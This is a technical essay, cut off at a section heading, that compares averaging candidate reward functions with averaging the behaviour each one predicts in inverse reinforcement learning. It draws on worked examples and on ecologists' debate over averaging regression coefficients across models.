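# Averaging reward functions versus averaging the behavior they predict

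## Two ways to combine rival accounts of an agent's goal

To predict what an agent such as a taxi driver, an animal or a piece of software will do, an observer can start by guessing its goal. Machine learning researchers write such a guess as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state, action or outcome, and assume that the agent seeks a high total. Several reward functions usually fit the agent's past behavior, some better than others, so any forecast of its next move has to draw on all of them.

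There are two obvious ways to combine rival accounts of an agent's goal. One is to average the reward functions and work out what an agent with the averaged reward would do. The other is to work out what an agent would do under each reward function and then average the forecasts. The two methods can give different forecasts, and in bad cases the forecasts have nothing in common. The question is when they differ, and which method to use for which purpose.

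### Rewards, policies and agents

Most of the technical work uses the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that makes one choice after another. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score a policy by the discounted total reward an agent can expect from following it. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible from then on. An optimal agent takes only actions with the highest value.

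The running example is a much smaller problem, in which an agent stands before three doors and opens one. The observer considers two candidate goals, each a reward function that might explain the agent's behavior. Candidate 1 assigns rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 to the left, middle and right doors, and candidate 2 assigns them 0, 0.6 and 1. Nothing happens after the door opens, so the value of each action is the reward behind that door. An optimal agent opens the left door under candidate 1 and the right door under candidate 2.

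People make mistakes, though, and a model that rules mistakes out fails at the first one it meets. Many inference methods therefore assume a Boltzmann agent, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times its value:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Here π is the policy, the sum runs over all available actions b, and the constant β sets how reliably the agent picks good actions. With β close to 0 the agent chooses almost at random, and as β grows it approaches the optimal agent. Under candidate 1 with β = 2, the agent opens the left door with probability 0.63, the middle with 0.28 and the right with 0.09. At β = 10 the left door's probability rises to 0.98. Skalse and Abate count one more standard model, an agent that maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. In a one-off choice like the doors, it behaves exactly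 as a Boltzmann agent does.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

Reinforcement learning finds behavior that earns high reward under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behavior. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) give the example of a self-driving car that has to merge onto a congested freeway. A learner can use recordings of earlier drivers on the entry ramps to estimate how a typical driver weighs speed and safety during the merge. According to the survey, researchers have used the same approach to predict taxi routes and pedestrian movements.

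The inference needs an assumption about how behavior depends on reward. Skalse and Abate call this assumption the behavioral model and treat it as a map P from reward functions to policies. The optimal agent and the Boltzmann agent are two choices of P. P also depends on the environment, since what an agent does depends on where its actions lead as well as on what it wants.

Even an observer who knows P exactly cannot in general work back from it to a single reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set is infinite. As Choi and Kim (2011) point out in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it includes every constant reward function, because an agent that is indifferent to everything has no reason to change its behavior.

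If two reward functions produce exactly the same expert behavior, no number of demonstrations can tell them apart (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) notes that when a person works on a single task, infinitely many other reward functions always yield the same policy as the person's true one.

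Some of the ambiguity is only a matter of notation. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of four states worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the same four states worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Both sets of values describe the same incentives in different units.

A less obvious case is potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state s. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, γΦ(s′) is added to its reward and Φ(s) is subtracted, where γ is the discount factor. The amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, because the subtraction comes one step later and is discounted by an extra factor of γ. Over the whole path, only the subtraction for the starting state remains, and the agent's choices cannot affect that. The reward can therefore change at every step while the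 behavior stays the same.

Other rival accounts disagree about what the agent values. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives an example with four states. In one state, the agent's preferred action leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. The agent's behavior is consistent with it valuing any one of these three states.

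Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is harmless for a Boltzmann agent as long as the environment stays the same, because every reward function that fits the agent's policy ranks all policies in the same order. This is no longer guaranteed if the environment or the discount factor changes, even slightly.

Suppose that until now the agent could only pull a lever that opened the left or right door at random, with equal odds, or walk away for a reward of 0. Pulling the lever is worth 0.5 on average under both candidate 1 and candidate 2, so they predict the same behavior however long the observer watches. Then someone removes the lever and lets the agent choose a door.

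Varied evidence helps identify the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for agents with a built-in bonus for randomness, observing behavior under the same reward with two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. But an observer can't always arrange these conditions.

What remains is to keep several candidates and weight them. Ramachandran and Amir do so with Bayes' theorem. They begin with a prior, a distribution of probability over reward functions before any data come in. They multiply the prior probability of each reward function by the probability that a Boltzmann agent with that reward would have acted as the observed agent did, and rescale the results so that they sum to one. The outcome is the posterior, the distribution of probability over candidates after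 the data have had their say. The weight of a candidate is its share of the posterior. (Where the candidates form a continuum, Ramachandran and Amir draw random samples from the posterior, and each sample can then serve as a candidate.)

In the three-door example, an observer who began with equal weights and watched only the lever still gives each candidate a weight of 0.5 when the doors become available. If a Boltzmann agent with β = 2 then opened the left door, the weight of candidate 1 would rise to 0.88. These weights describe the observer's uncertainty about which goal the agent has, not how much the agent wants each one.

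### Averaging before or after the prediction

Write R₁, …, Rₙ for the candidates and w₁, …, wₙ for their weights, which sum to one. The first procedure computes

P(w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ)

and the second computes

w₁P(R₁) + … + wₙP(Rₙ).

The expression inside the first P is the averaged reward, a single reward function that assigns each state, action or outcome the weighted mean of the candidates' rewards. The observer applies P to it once. The second expression is the mixed prediction. To compute it, the observer applies P to each candidate separately and takes the weighted mean of the resulting probabilities, without combining the candidates' rewards.

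For an agent that picks the best door, the two procedures come out as follows.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward under candidate 1 (weight ½) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Reward under candidate 2 (weight ½) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Averaged reward | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Predicted probability, from the averaged reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted probability, from mixing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The averaged reward is highest in the middle, so the first procedure predicts the middle door with certainty. The second procedure averages the predictions, which gives the left and right doors probability one half each and the middle door zero. Both observers use the same candidate reward functions, weights and model of how the agent chooses. They differ only in whether they average before or after predicting the agent's choice, yet each assigns probability zero to what the other predicts.

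Choi and Kim found a related problem in an ordinary inference task. Their agent moves along a chain of five states. One action moves it a step right with probability 0.6 and a step left with probability 0.4; the other always returns it to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, which makes the first action optimal everywhere, and the data show the agent taking it everywhere. Choi and Kim treated the rewards at the two ends as unknown and averaged the reward function over the posterior. Even with a prior centered on the true rewards, an agent with the averaged reward would take the second action in the leftmost state, contradicting the data used to compute the posterior. With a uniform prior, the averaged reward led to the wrong action in two of the five states.

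Choi and Kim attribute the failure to the posterior weight on reward functions that are inconsistent with the data. They keep only the most probable reward function instead of averaging. This works well on their chain, but it discards the other candidates, and it gives no answer in the doors example because the two candidates tie.

Researchers currently use both procedures, sometimes in the same work. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to recover the objective behind a language model's behavior. They treat the prompt as the state and the model's completion as the action, and they define a completion's reward as a weighted sum of its features. They infer a posterior over reward functions from pairs of completions to the same prompt, one from a model trained to be less toxic and one from the same model before that training.

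Bou and colleagues then use the posterior in two ways. To flag prompts on which nobody should trust the inferred reward, they measure the uncertainty in a predicted preference averaged over the whole posterior. This is a mixed prediction, though of preferences between completions rather than of actions. To retrain the original model, they use the averaged reward, which is the posterior mean. They report that this reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. That result is evidence about the averaged reward as a training target, but it doesn't show how well the same average would predict what an agent with an unknown goal will do.

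Ecologists faced the same choice with regression models. When several models fit their data, they could average the models' predictions or the regression coefficients. A coefficient is the change in the predicted response per unit change in one predictor, with the model's other predictors held fixed. In *Model averaging and muddled multimodel inferences*, Cade (2015) argued that averaged coefficients can be meaningless, while averaging predictions is a reasonable way to account for uncertainty about the model.

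## Why ecologists were told to stop averaging regression coefficients

Cade criticized a habit that many ecologists had learned from Kenneth Burnham and David Anderson, two researchers at a fish and wildlife unit in Colorado. Their 1998 textbook, revised in 2002, taught readers to fit several regression models to the same data, weight each model by its support from the data, and draw conclusions from the whole set instead of from the single best model. *Model weights and the foundations of multimodel inference* (Link and Barker, 2006) credits the book with a major shift in ecology away from hypothesis testing.

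Burnham and Anderson also taught readers to average each predictor's coefficient across the models. Cade wanted ecologists to stop doing this immediately. He argued that the coefficients have no common scale, that the usual score for a predictor's importance ranks models instead of predictors, and that averaged coefficients give wrong predictions when a model is nonlinear. Other ecologists largely accepted his points about importance and prediction but argued over his claim about scale.

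### Akaike weights and the averaged coefficient

The weights come from Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, a score that combines how well a model fits with how many parameters it needs:

AIC = −2 log(L) + 2k

Here k is the number of parameters and L is the maximum likelihood, meaning the probability of the data under the parameter values that fit them best. Lower scores are better. The Akaike weight of model j is

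wⱼ = exp(−AICⱼ / 2) / Σₘ exp(−AICₘ / 2)

where the sum runs over all the models in the set, so the weights sum to one. A model that scores 2 points worse than another gets 0.37 times its weight. By the rule of thumb that Petraitis and Dudgeon (2015), in *Variation in recruitment and the establishment of alternative community states*, take from the textbook, a model within 2 points of the best still has substantial support. With small samples, analysts use a version called AICc, which charges more for each parameter.

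Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, show that a Bayesian can get the same weights from what they call a "savvy" prior, which depends on the sample size and the number of parameters in each model. Link and Barker object that this prior strongly favors complex models, sometimes so strongly that it effectively excludes nearly all the others before any data come in. Their objection is relevant to choosing weights, but the problem with averaging coefficients arises whatever the weights are.

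Once the analyst has weighted the models, averaging their predictions is simple. Averaging a predictor's coefficient requires another choice, because some models leave the predictor out. The analyst can count its coefficient as zero in those models, or average only over the models that include it and rescale their weights to sum to one.

*Considerations for assessing model averaging of regression coefficients* (Banner and Higgs, 2017) illustrates the choice with three models weighted 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the first of which omits the predictor. If the predictor's coefficient is 2 in the second model and 4 in the third, the weighted average is 1.98 when the first model's coefficient is counted as zero and 3 when that model is left out.

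They suspect that the habit of interpreting averaged coefficients grew out of a computational shortcut. A linear model predicts by multiplying each predictor by its coefficient and adding up the results. Write X for the predictor values and bⱼ for the coefficients of model j, with zeros for the predictors it omits. Then

Σⱼ wⱼ (X bⱼ) = X (Σⱼ wⱼ bⱼ)

The left side of the equation is the average of every model's predictions, and the right side is a single prediction from the averaged coefficients. With 13 predictors there are 8,192 possible models but only 14 averaged coefficients, counting the intercept, so using the right side saves a lot of work. But researchers also started to read the averaged coefficients as the overall effects of the predictors, which the equation does not justify.

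### Whether the coefficients share a scale

Cade made his case with data that Burnham and Anderson had analyzed at length. The response is the first-year college grade average of each of 20 students. The four predictors are their math and verbal scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, and their high-school grades in math and English. Eight of the 15 candidate models include the SAT math score. Its coefficient is 0.0032 grade points per SAT point when it is the only predictor and 0.0020 when all four predictors are in the model.

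The coefficient changes because the predictors are correlated. In these data, a student who scores one point higher on SAT math has on average a high-school math grade 0.0029 points higher, and each point of high-school math goes with another 0.233 points of college grade. The product is 0.00067. Adding high-school math to the model lowers the SAT coefficient by exactly that much, from 0.00318 to 0.00251, because the original coefficient included some of the effect that the new model assigns to high-school math.

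A result known as the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem describes the general case. Take the predictor of interest, X₁, and regress it on all the other predictors in the model. Call what is left over r: it is the part of X₁ that the other predictors can't account for. The coefficient of X₁ in the full regression is then the slope of the response y on that leftover part:

b₁ = Cov(r, y) / Var(r)

The numerator is the covariance between the leftover part, r, and the response, and the denominator is the variance of r. If X₁ is uncorrelated with the other predictors, r equals X₁ apart from a constant, and the coefficient is the same in every model. Otherwise, r and its variance change depending on which other predictors are in the model.

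Cade concludes from this that a one-point change in SAT math is a different quantity in different models, so averaging the coefficients amounts to averaging numbers with different units. He measures the change in scale with the partial standard deviation, which is roughly the standard deviation of r (the exact version corrects for the number of predictors). It ranges from 112 to 166 SAT points across the eight models. He proposes multiplying each coefficient by its partial standard deviation before averaging, so that every coefficient gives the change in grade per partial standard deviation.

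| Other predictors in the model | Weight | SAT math coefficient | Partial standard deviation | Rescaled coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 | 0.0032 | 166 | 0.53 |
| SAT verbal | 0.269 | 0.0026 | 152 | 0.40 |
| High-school math | 0.103 | 0.0025 | 142 | 0.36 |
| High-school English | 0.006 | 0.0030 | 128 | 0.38 |
| SAT verbal, high-school math | 0.454 | 0.0022 | 140 | 0.31 |
| SAT verbal, high-school English | 0.044 | 0.0026 | 127 | 0.33 |
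| High-school math and English | 0.028 | 0.0021 | 112 | 0.24 |
| All three | 0.066 | 0.0020 | 115 | 0.23 |

Burnham and Anderson's average of the raw coefficients is 0.0024. Cade averages the rescaled coefficients, then converts the result back to SAT points using the partial standard deviation from the model with all four predictors. He gets a slope of 0.0029, which is 23% steeper and has a 38% larger standard error. Rescaling changes almost nothing for the other three predictors. The correlations among the predictors are mild by the usual diagnostics, so Cade expects larger problems in ordinary field data.

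Andrew Tyre, a professor of wildlife ecology, agrees with much of Cade's paper but not with this point. His *Does model averaging make sense?* goes through the regression equation term by term. The response is in grade points, so each coefficient times its predictor must be too. The coefficient of SAT math must therefore be in grade points per SAT point, whatever else is in the model. The formulas that Cade derives from the theorem all pass the same check. Adding a predictor can change the coefficient's size or sign, but not its units.

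Tyre is right about this, and Cade's own table supports him. If two measurements differ only because one is in feet and the other in meters, converting them to a common unit makes them agree. Cade's rescaling instead makes the coefficients differ more. The largest raw coefficient is 1.6 times the smallest, while the largest rescaled coefficient is 2.3 times the smallest. The repaired average of 0.0029, which Cade expresses on the scale of the four-predictor model, is also 45% above that model's own coefficient. Cade asked for more work on the repair's statistical performance before anyone used it routinely, but Harrison, Donaldson and colleagues (2018) pass it on as his recommendation in *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology*, a how-to guide for biologists.

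Shared units are not enough to make an average useful, though. Heights and widths are both in meters, and their average is rarely of interest. A similar question arises with reward functions, since the numbers in two of them may not be comparable.

### Whether the coefficients measure the same thing

The older objection is that a coefficient's meaning depends on which other variables are in the model. *Bayesian model averaging* (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 1999) is a tutorial on combining models by their posterior probabilities. In a comment on it, the statistician David Draper wrote that the coefficient of x₁ in a regression on x₁ alone is "a different beast" from its coefficient in a regression on x₁ and x₂. Cade acknowledges that Draper raised this objection first.

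Banner and Higgs illustrate the difference with data on 96 species of mammal. One model relates brain weight to length of gestation. Another adds body size, which is strongly correlated with gestation (0.85, with both on a logarithmic scale). In the first model, the coefficient of gestation measures how brain weight differs between mammals with long and short gestations, and much of that difference arises because big animals have both long gestations and big brains. In the second, it measures the difference among mammals of similar size. A biologist might want either number, but it's hard to think of a question that a mixture of the two would answer.

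Walker (2017), in *A Defense of Model Averaging*, replies that this is true only if the researcher wants to describe the data. A researcher who wants to know what would happen if they changed a predictor is looking for a causal effect, which doesn't depend on which other variables they happened to measure. On this view, a predictor's coefficient in a small model and its coefficient in a larger model containing the small one both estimate the same effect, and each is off by an unknown amount because of omitted variables.

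*An even more compact defense of coefficient model averaging* applies the argument to an example that Draper suggested. Researchers want to know whether the contraceptive pill raises blood pressure. Older women have higher blood pressure and are less likely to take the pill. One model includes only the pill, and the other also includes age. Draper would say that the pill's coefficients in the two models measure different things. Walker answers that the researchers want to estimate the effect of the pill with both models, so they can meaningfully average the two coefficients.

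Suppose the pill raises blood pressure by 4 units, each year of age adds half a unit, and women on the pill are on average 8 years younger than women who aren't. The model without age estimates no effect, because the women's youth lowers their blood pressure by the same 4 units that the pill adds. The model with age estimates the full 4. Both are meant to estimate the same quantity, as Walker says, but a researcher who knows about age has no reason to move the estimate from 4 towards 0. Akaike weights don't help, because they measure how well each model is expected to predict, not how badly confounded it is. The case for averaging is better when nobody knows which model is more biased.

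Walker's defense also works only if there is a single effect to estimate, and there isn't one in the example behind the harshest conclusions of Cade's paper. In that example, from 2013, Rice and colleagues modeled the distribution of the greater sage-grouse, a declining ground bird, in northwestern Colorado. They divided the land into squares of one square kilometer and related the number of times they located each radio-tagged bird in a square to the proportions of up to 12 land-cover types in it. Their breeding-season analysis averaged coefficients over 2,049 models.

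Shares of a square sum to one, so more sagebrush has to mean less of something else. The effect of adding sagebrush therefore depends on what it replaces, and what it replaces depends on which other cover types the model holds fixed. Cade simulated data of this kind, and Tyre reran the simulation to see whether averaged coefficients would mislead anyone. There are 200 sites and four habitats, which I will call A, B, C and D. Apart from a sliver of urban land, they fill each site. The expected number of birds follows

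log(expected count) = −5.8 + 6.3 A + 15.2 B

so A is good habitat, B is better, and C and D contribute nothing. Tyre fitted all 16 combinations of habitats. Six models shared practically all the weight, and in those six the coefficient of A ranged from −8.4 to 6.8. Its average, counting zero where a model left A out, was 1.6 with a standard error of 5.8. The true value is 6.3.

Tyre considers this a success. The 95% interval runs from −9.8 to 13.1, which includes the true value, and its width shows that these data contain little information about which habitats the birds select. He argues that an averaged coefficient leads to the right conclusion when its standard error reflects the uncertainty, even in a case that Cade designed to be difficult.

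But the data contain plenty of information, and Tyre's own results show it. Take the model with A and B. If A grows while B stays fixed, the extra A must replace C or D, so the log count should rise by 6.3 per unit. In the model with A, C and D, the extra A must replace B, so the log count should change by 6.3 − 15.2 = −8.9. The coefficients of 6.8 and −8.4 are both good estimates, of different swaps. Subtracting one habitat's coefficient from another's gives the effect of each swap in each model:

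| Habitats in the model | Weight | Coefficient of A | A replaces B | A replaces C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.27 | 6.8 | −8.4 | 6.8 |
| B, C, D | 0.27 | (left out) | −8.4 | 6.9 |
| A, C, D | 0.16 | −8.4 | −8.4 | 6.8 |
| A, B, C | 0.11 | 6.2 | −8.5 | 7.3 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.10 | −2.0 | −8.5 | 6.9 |
| A, B, D | 0.10 | 6.7 | −8.5 | 6.7 |
| True values | | 6.3 | −8.9 | 6.3 |

The six models give very different coefficients for A but nearly the same predictions for what happens when one habitat replaces another, which is the only kind of change that can occur. If a tenth of a site changes from B to A, all six predict that the expected count will fall by more than half. A researcher who looked only at "1.6, standard error 5.8" would miss this. So I think Cade reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason (units), at least for predictors like these.

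Cade thinks a sensible average requires two conditions besides a common scale. The rescaled coefficients should cluster around a single peak, since the mean of two separate clusters describes neither, and each coefficient should be interpretable by itself. The second condition rules out most models with interactions, in which the effect of one predictor depends on the value of another, and most models with squared terms, in which the coefficients of a predictor and its square must be interpreted together. Tyre agrees about interactions, because when a model includes one between X₁ and X₂, the coefficient of X₁ describes the effect of X₁ only where X₂ is zero.

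The college grades meet all of Cade's conditions, but land-cover shares don't, because their coefficients still form several clusters after rescaling. Cade suspects that no rescaling will make averaged coefficients interpretable for perhaps the majority of models, and he suggests looking at the separate estimates instead. Banner and Higgs similarly recommend plotting the average below the estimates from the separate models, each with its weight, so that a researcher can see what went into the average before deciding whether to rely on it.

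### Better estimates for the wrong reason

Averaged coefficients can still be more accurate than the alternatives. Walker used a simulation to compare four ways to estimate effects: averaging, picking the best model, fitting the full model with every predictor, and ridge regression, which fits the full model but penalizes large coefficients. The more correlated the predictors were, the better averaging and ridge regression did relative to the other two.

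Those two methods did well for the same reason. When an analyst counts a coefficient as zero in every model that omits the predictor, the average moves towards zero. Statisticians call this shrinkage and often do it on purpose, because with many parameters and few data it reduces random error more than it increases bias. Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues (2018) reviewed the literature in the *Supporting information to “Model averaging in ecology”* and found that averaged parameters were regularly closer to the truth than estimates from single models. They concluded that averaging parameters may work "but for the wrong reason", and they still discourage it for regression models.

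They also argue against interpreting the averaged coefficients. These usually form a model with the same structure as the full model, which was already one of the candidates. The full model's own best-fitting coefficients fit the data better, so they question why the averaged ones should be better to interpret. The same argument would count against ridge regression, which also gives up some fit on purpose and which Dormann and colleagues recommend. But ridge regression estimates all the coefficients together under one explicit penalty. Cade objects that averaging combines coefficients from separate fits, so neither the coefficients nor their standard errors properly reflect how the predictors depend on one another.

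Bolker (2024), in *Multimodel Approaches Are Not the Best Way to Understand Multifactorial Systems*, asks why ecologists fit the smaller models at all. Suppose a researcher wants to know how plant productivity and fire affect the number of species in an area. The standard approach is to fit five models: one with neither factor, one with each factor alone, one with both, and one with both and their interaction. But the researcher already believes that both factors matter and wants to know how much, and four of the five models leave out an effect that the researcher thinks exists.

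Bolker would fit the full model, with a penalty or a Bayesian prior if there are too many predictors for the data. If productivity and fire are so strongly correlated that nobody can separate their effects, the full model will give wide intervals for both, and the researcher can still test whether the two together matter. Bolker notes, citing earlier work by Freckleton, that averaging instead pulls the coefficients of correlated predictors towards each other, making weak effects look stronger and strong effects weaker.

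He also disputes Tyre's view that the standard errors are reassuring. In several simulation studies, confidence intervals built by the best-known averaging methods contained the true value only about 80% or 90% of the time, less often than they should have. Tyre's interval did contain it, but that interval came from a single simulated dataset and was so wide that it was very unlikely to miss.

### What a summed weight measures

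Ecologists also use Akaike weights to rank predictors. They add up the weights of all the models that include a predictor and call the total its relative importance. Cade objects that each weight applies to a whole model, so a predictor with a tiny effect can have a high total because it appears alongside strong predictors in models that fit well.

In the college data the totals are 1.00 for SAT math, 0.83 for SAT verbal, 0.65 for high-school math and 0.15 for high-school English. Cade compares them with a score based on the size of each coefficient relative to its standard error. He computes this score within each model and then averages it, which gives 1.00, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.14 for the same predictors. The order doesn't change, but SAT verbal and high-school math now look about half as important as SAT math, much less than the totals suggested.

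In the starker case of the sage-grouse analysis, Rice and colleagues put sagebrush in every model, so its total had to be 1.0. Mountain shrub's total was also 1.0. When Cade divided the averaged coefficients by their standard errors, sagebrush scored 0.80, below mountain shrub (1.47), grassland (1.34), other shrubland (1.30) and land along rivers (1.28). He treats these ratios as only a rough indication because they depend on averaged coefficients, which he doesn't trust.

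Banner and Higgs found a similar problem in a study that predicts the body fat of 251 men from 13 measurements. They used Bayesian posterior probabilities instead of Akaike weights. Models that include wrist circumference have a combined probability of 0.55, which makes wrist circumference "important" by a common threshold of 0.5. But the model with wrist circumference alone isn't among the 500 most probable. Wrist circumference is useful only in combination with other measurements, and the second most probable model combines it with weight and abdomen circumference.

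Even Tyre rejects summed weights. In his simulation, the four habitats had summed weights of 0.84, 0.73, 0.63 and 0.62, although the last two have no term in the equation that generated the data. Only Harrison and colleagues partly defend the totals. They accept Cade's criticism but still consider the totals useful evidence if researchers report them alongside effect sizes. That seems fair, as long as nobody reads 0.63 as a measure of how much a habitat matters.

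### Averaged coefficients in nonlinear models

The shortcut from averaged coefficients to averaged predictions depends on the model being linear, and many ecological models are not. To predict whether a species occupies a site, for instance, ecologists often use logistic regression. It adds up the predictors times their coefficients, as a linear model does, but then converts the sum η (the linear predictor) into a probability:

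p = 1 / (1 + exp(−η))

Two equally weighted logistic models might give linear predictors of 0 and 4 for the same site. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, so the averaged prediction is 0.74. Averaging the coefficients first gives a linear predictor of 2, which converts to a probability of 0.88.

The gap arises because the curve flattens as the probability approaches one. Raising the linear predictor from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the probability, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.10. The probability at the midpoint of the linear predictors is therefore well above the midpoint of the two probabilities. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which describes how the average of a curved function differs from the function of the average.

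Rice and colleagues made this mistake with a model for counts, in which the expected number of sightings is a nonlinear function of the linear predictor. In Cade's view, they made it worse by converting the averaged counts into probabilities that birds would be present. The conversion was most sensitive where birds were rare or absent, but their data contained only squares with at least one sighting.

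Averaging the coefficients can be defended here. A logistic model is linear in the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, which statisticians call the link scale. Averaging the coefficients therefore gives the same result as averaging the log-odds, 2 in the example, and an analyst who stays on that scale is consistent.

The defense is correct, but it doesn't make 0.88 the right probability. Suppose there are 100 such sites and the two models are equally likely to be true. The species occupies about 50 sites if the first model is true and about 98 if the second is. The expected number is 74, so someone who plans for 88 will overestimate by about 14 sites on average, even though they averaged consistently.

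How much this matters depends on how far apart the models are. Dormann and colleagues say that the logistic and logarithmic curves are often close enough to straight lines for the shortcut to be acceptable. For two logistic models with linear predictors of 0 and 1, the averaged prediction is 0.616 and the shortcut gives 0.622, a difference too small to notice in the field. Cade grants that the error is sometimes small but asks why anyone would risk it when the correct calculation is available. Tyre defends averaged coefficients for other purposes but tells readers never to make predictions with them.

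### Averaging the predictions

None of these authors objects to averaging predictions, and Tyre says it is always OK. Banner and Higgs explain that models can predict different values but are still predicting the same quantity. Two models can have different predictors, or even different mathematical forms, and both predict the number of birds at a site. Cade suggests finding out what a predictor does by averaging the models' predictions at several of its values and comparing the results. Even Bolker, who would drop most uses of multiple models, thinks information criteria suit researchers whose main interest is prediction, although he expects penalized regression to do better in many cases.

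Averaging models can be legitimate without improving the result. Banner and Higgs modeled the time of day at which most Weddell seals lie on the Antarctic ice. Averaging over eight models put the peak between 16:13 and 17:13 with 95% probability, and the largest model alone put it between 16:14 and 17:14. The extra work did not improve the estimate, and it made the interval somewhat harder to interpret because the averaged models adjust for different conditions.

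Averaging can also make predictions worse. Dormann and colleagues worked out when a weighted average of two predictions has a smaller expected squared error than the better of the two. Suppose neither prediction is biased, and the errors of the second are typically twice as large as those of the first. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best average gives the second model a weight of 0.2 and cuts the expected squared error by a fifth. If their correlation is 0.5, the best weight for the second model is zero, and any averaging hurts. Models fitted to the same data tend to make similar errors, so the second situation is common. The weights must also be estimated from the same limited data, and Dormann and colleagues found that errors in the weights often cancelled the small remaining benefit of averaging.

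## Whether the numbers in two reward functions can be compared

Cade's first objection to averaged coefficients was that they lack a common scale. This is wrong for linear regression, where the unit comes from the response variable. Reward functions have no such unit, because the observer sees the agent's choices but never its reward, and many different sets of reward values lead to the same choices.

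One way to test whether this matters is to change the numbers in a candidate reward function without changing the behavior it predicts, then average again. If the averaged reward function now predicts different behavior, the earlier prediction depended on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Averaging the predicted behaviors gives the same result before and after the change, because it uses only the behavior each candidate predicts.

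### Constants and shaping

Suppose the observer adds 5 to the reward for each of the three doors under candidate 1. An agent with that goal still opens the left door. The averaged reward rises by 2.5 at every door, so it still predicts that the agent will open the middle one. If the observer adds c₁ to one candidate and c₂ to the other, the average changes by the same amount, w₁c₁ + w₂c₂, at every door.

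Adding a constant to a reward function is only safe for a single choice. If an agent makes many choices and can decide when to stop, a constant added to every step changes its incentives. An agent that loses 1 per step will stop as soon as it can. If we add 2 to every step, it gains 1 per step and will continue as long as it can.

For sequences of choices, the harmless change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that this preserves optimal behavior. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), show that shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays best.

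Averaging survives shaping because the average of several shaping terms is itself a shaping term. If the observer shapes each candidate i with its own Φᵢ, the averaged reward changes by

Σᵢ wᵢ (γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s)) = γΦ̄(s′) − Φ̄(s)

where Φ̄ is the weighted mean of the Φᵢ. This does require every candidate to use the same discount factor.

Other bonuses can change which behavior is best. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. A shaping term would have subtracted the bonus when the agent rode away. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best behavior when nothing is known about the environment.

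An observer who knows the environment can change a reward function in more ways without changing the behavior it predicts. Skalse and colleagues describe one such change, redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. At the lever in the earlier example, the two candidates and their average are all redistributions of each other, so they predict the same behavior there. But Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can give a reward function any expected rewards for the actions whose consequences differ in a new environment.

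### Rescaling and reordering the doors

Multiplying a candidate's rewards by 10 doesn't change what an optimal agent with that goal would do. Lowering the middle door's reward from 0.6 to 0.4 doesn't either, because the order of the doors under each candidate stays the same. But each change alters the behavior predicted by averaging the rewards.

| | Left | Middle | Right | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
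| Average of the original candidates | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Middle |
| Candidate 1 multiplied by 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 0.5 | Left |
| Candidate 2 multiplied by 10 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 5 | Right |
| Middle door lowered to 0.4 in both | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Left or right |

A factor much smaller than 10 is enough to change the result. If the observer multiplies candidate 1 by k, the middle door wins only while k is between 2/3 and 1.5.

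The reason is that a scale and a weight do the same job in the average:

0.5 × 10R₁ + 0.5 × R₂ = 5.5 × (0.91R₁ + 0.09R₂)

Multiplying candidate 1's rewards by 10 gives the same forecast as leaving the numbers alone and treating candidate 1 as ten times as probable as candidate 2. A change of units can therefore cancel the effect of the weights, however carefully the observer worked them out from the data.

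Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model for a language model needs only to rank responses correctly, so any order-preserving transformation of the true reward will do. This is enough for picking the best response with one reward model, but it doesn't justify averaging two such models, because the average also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

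### What other choices would reveal

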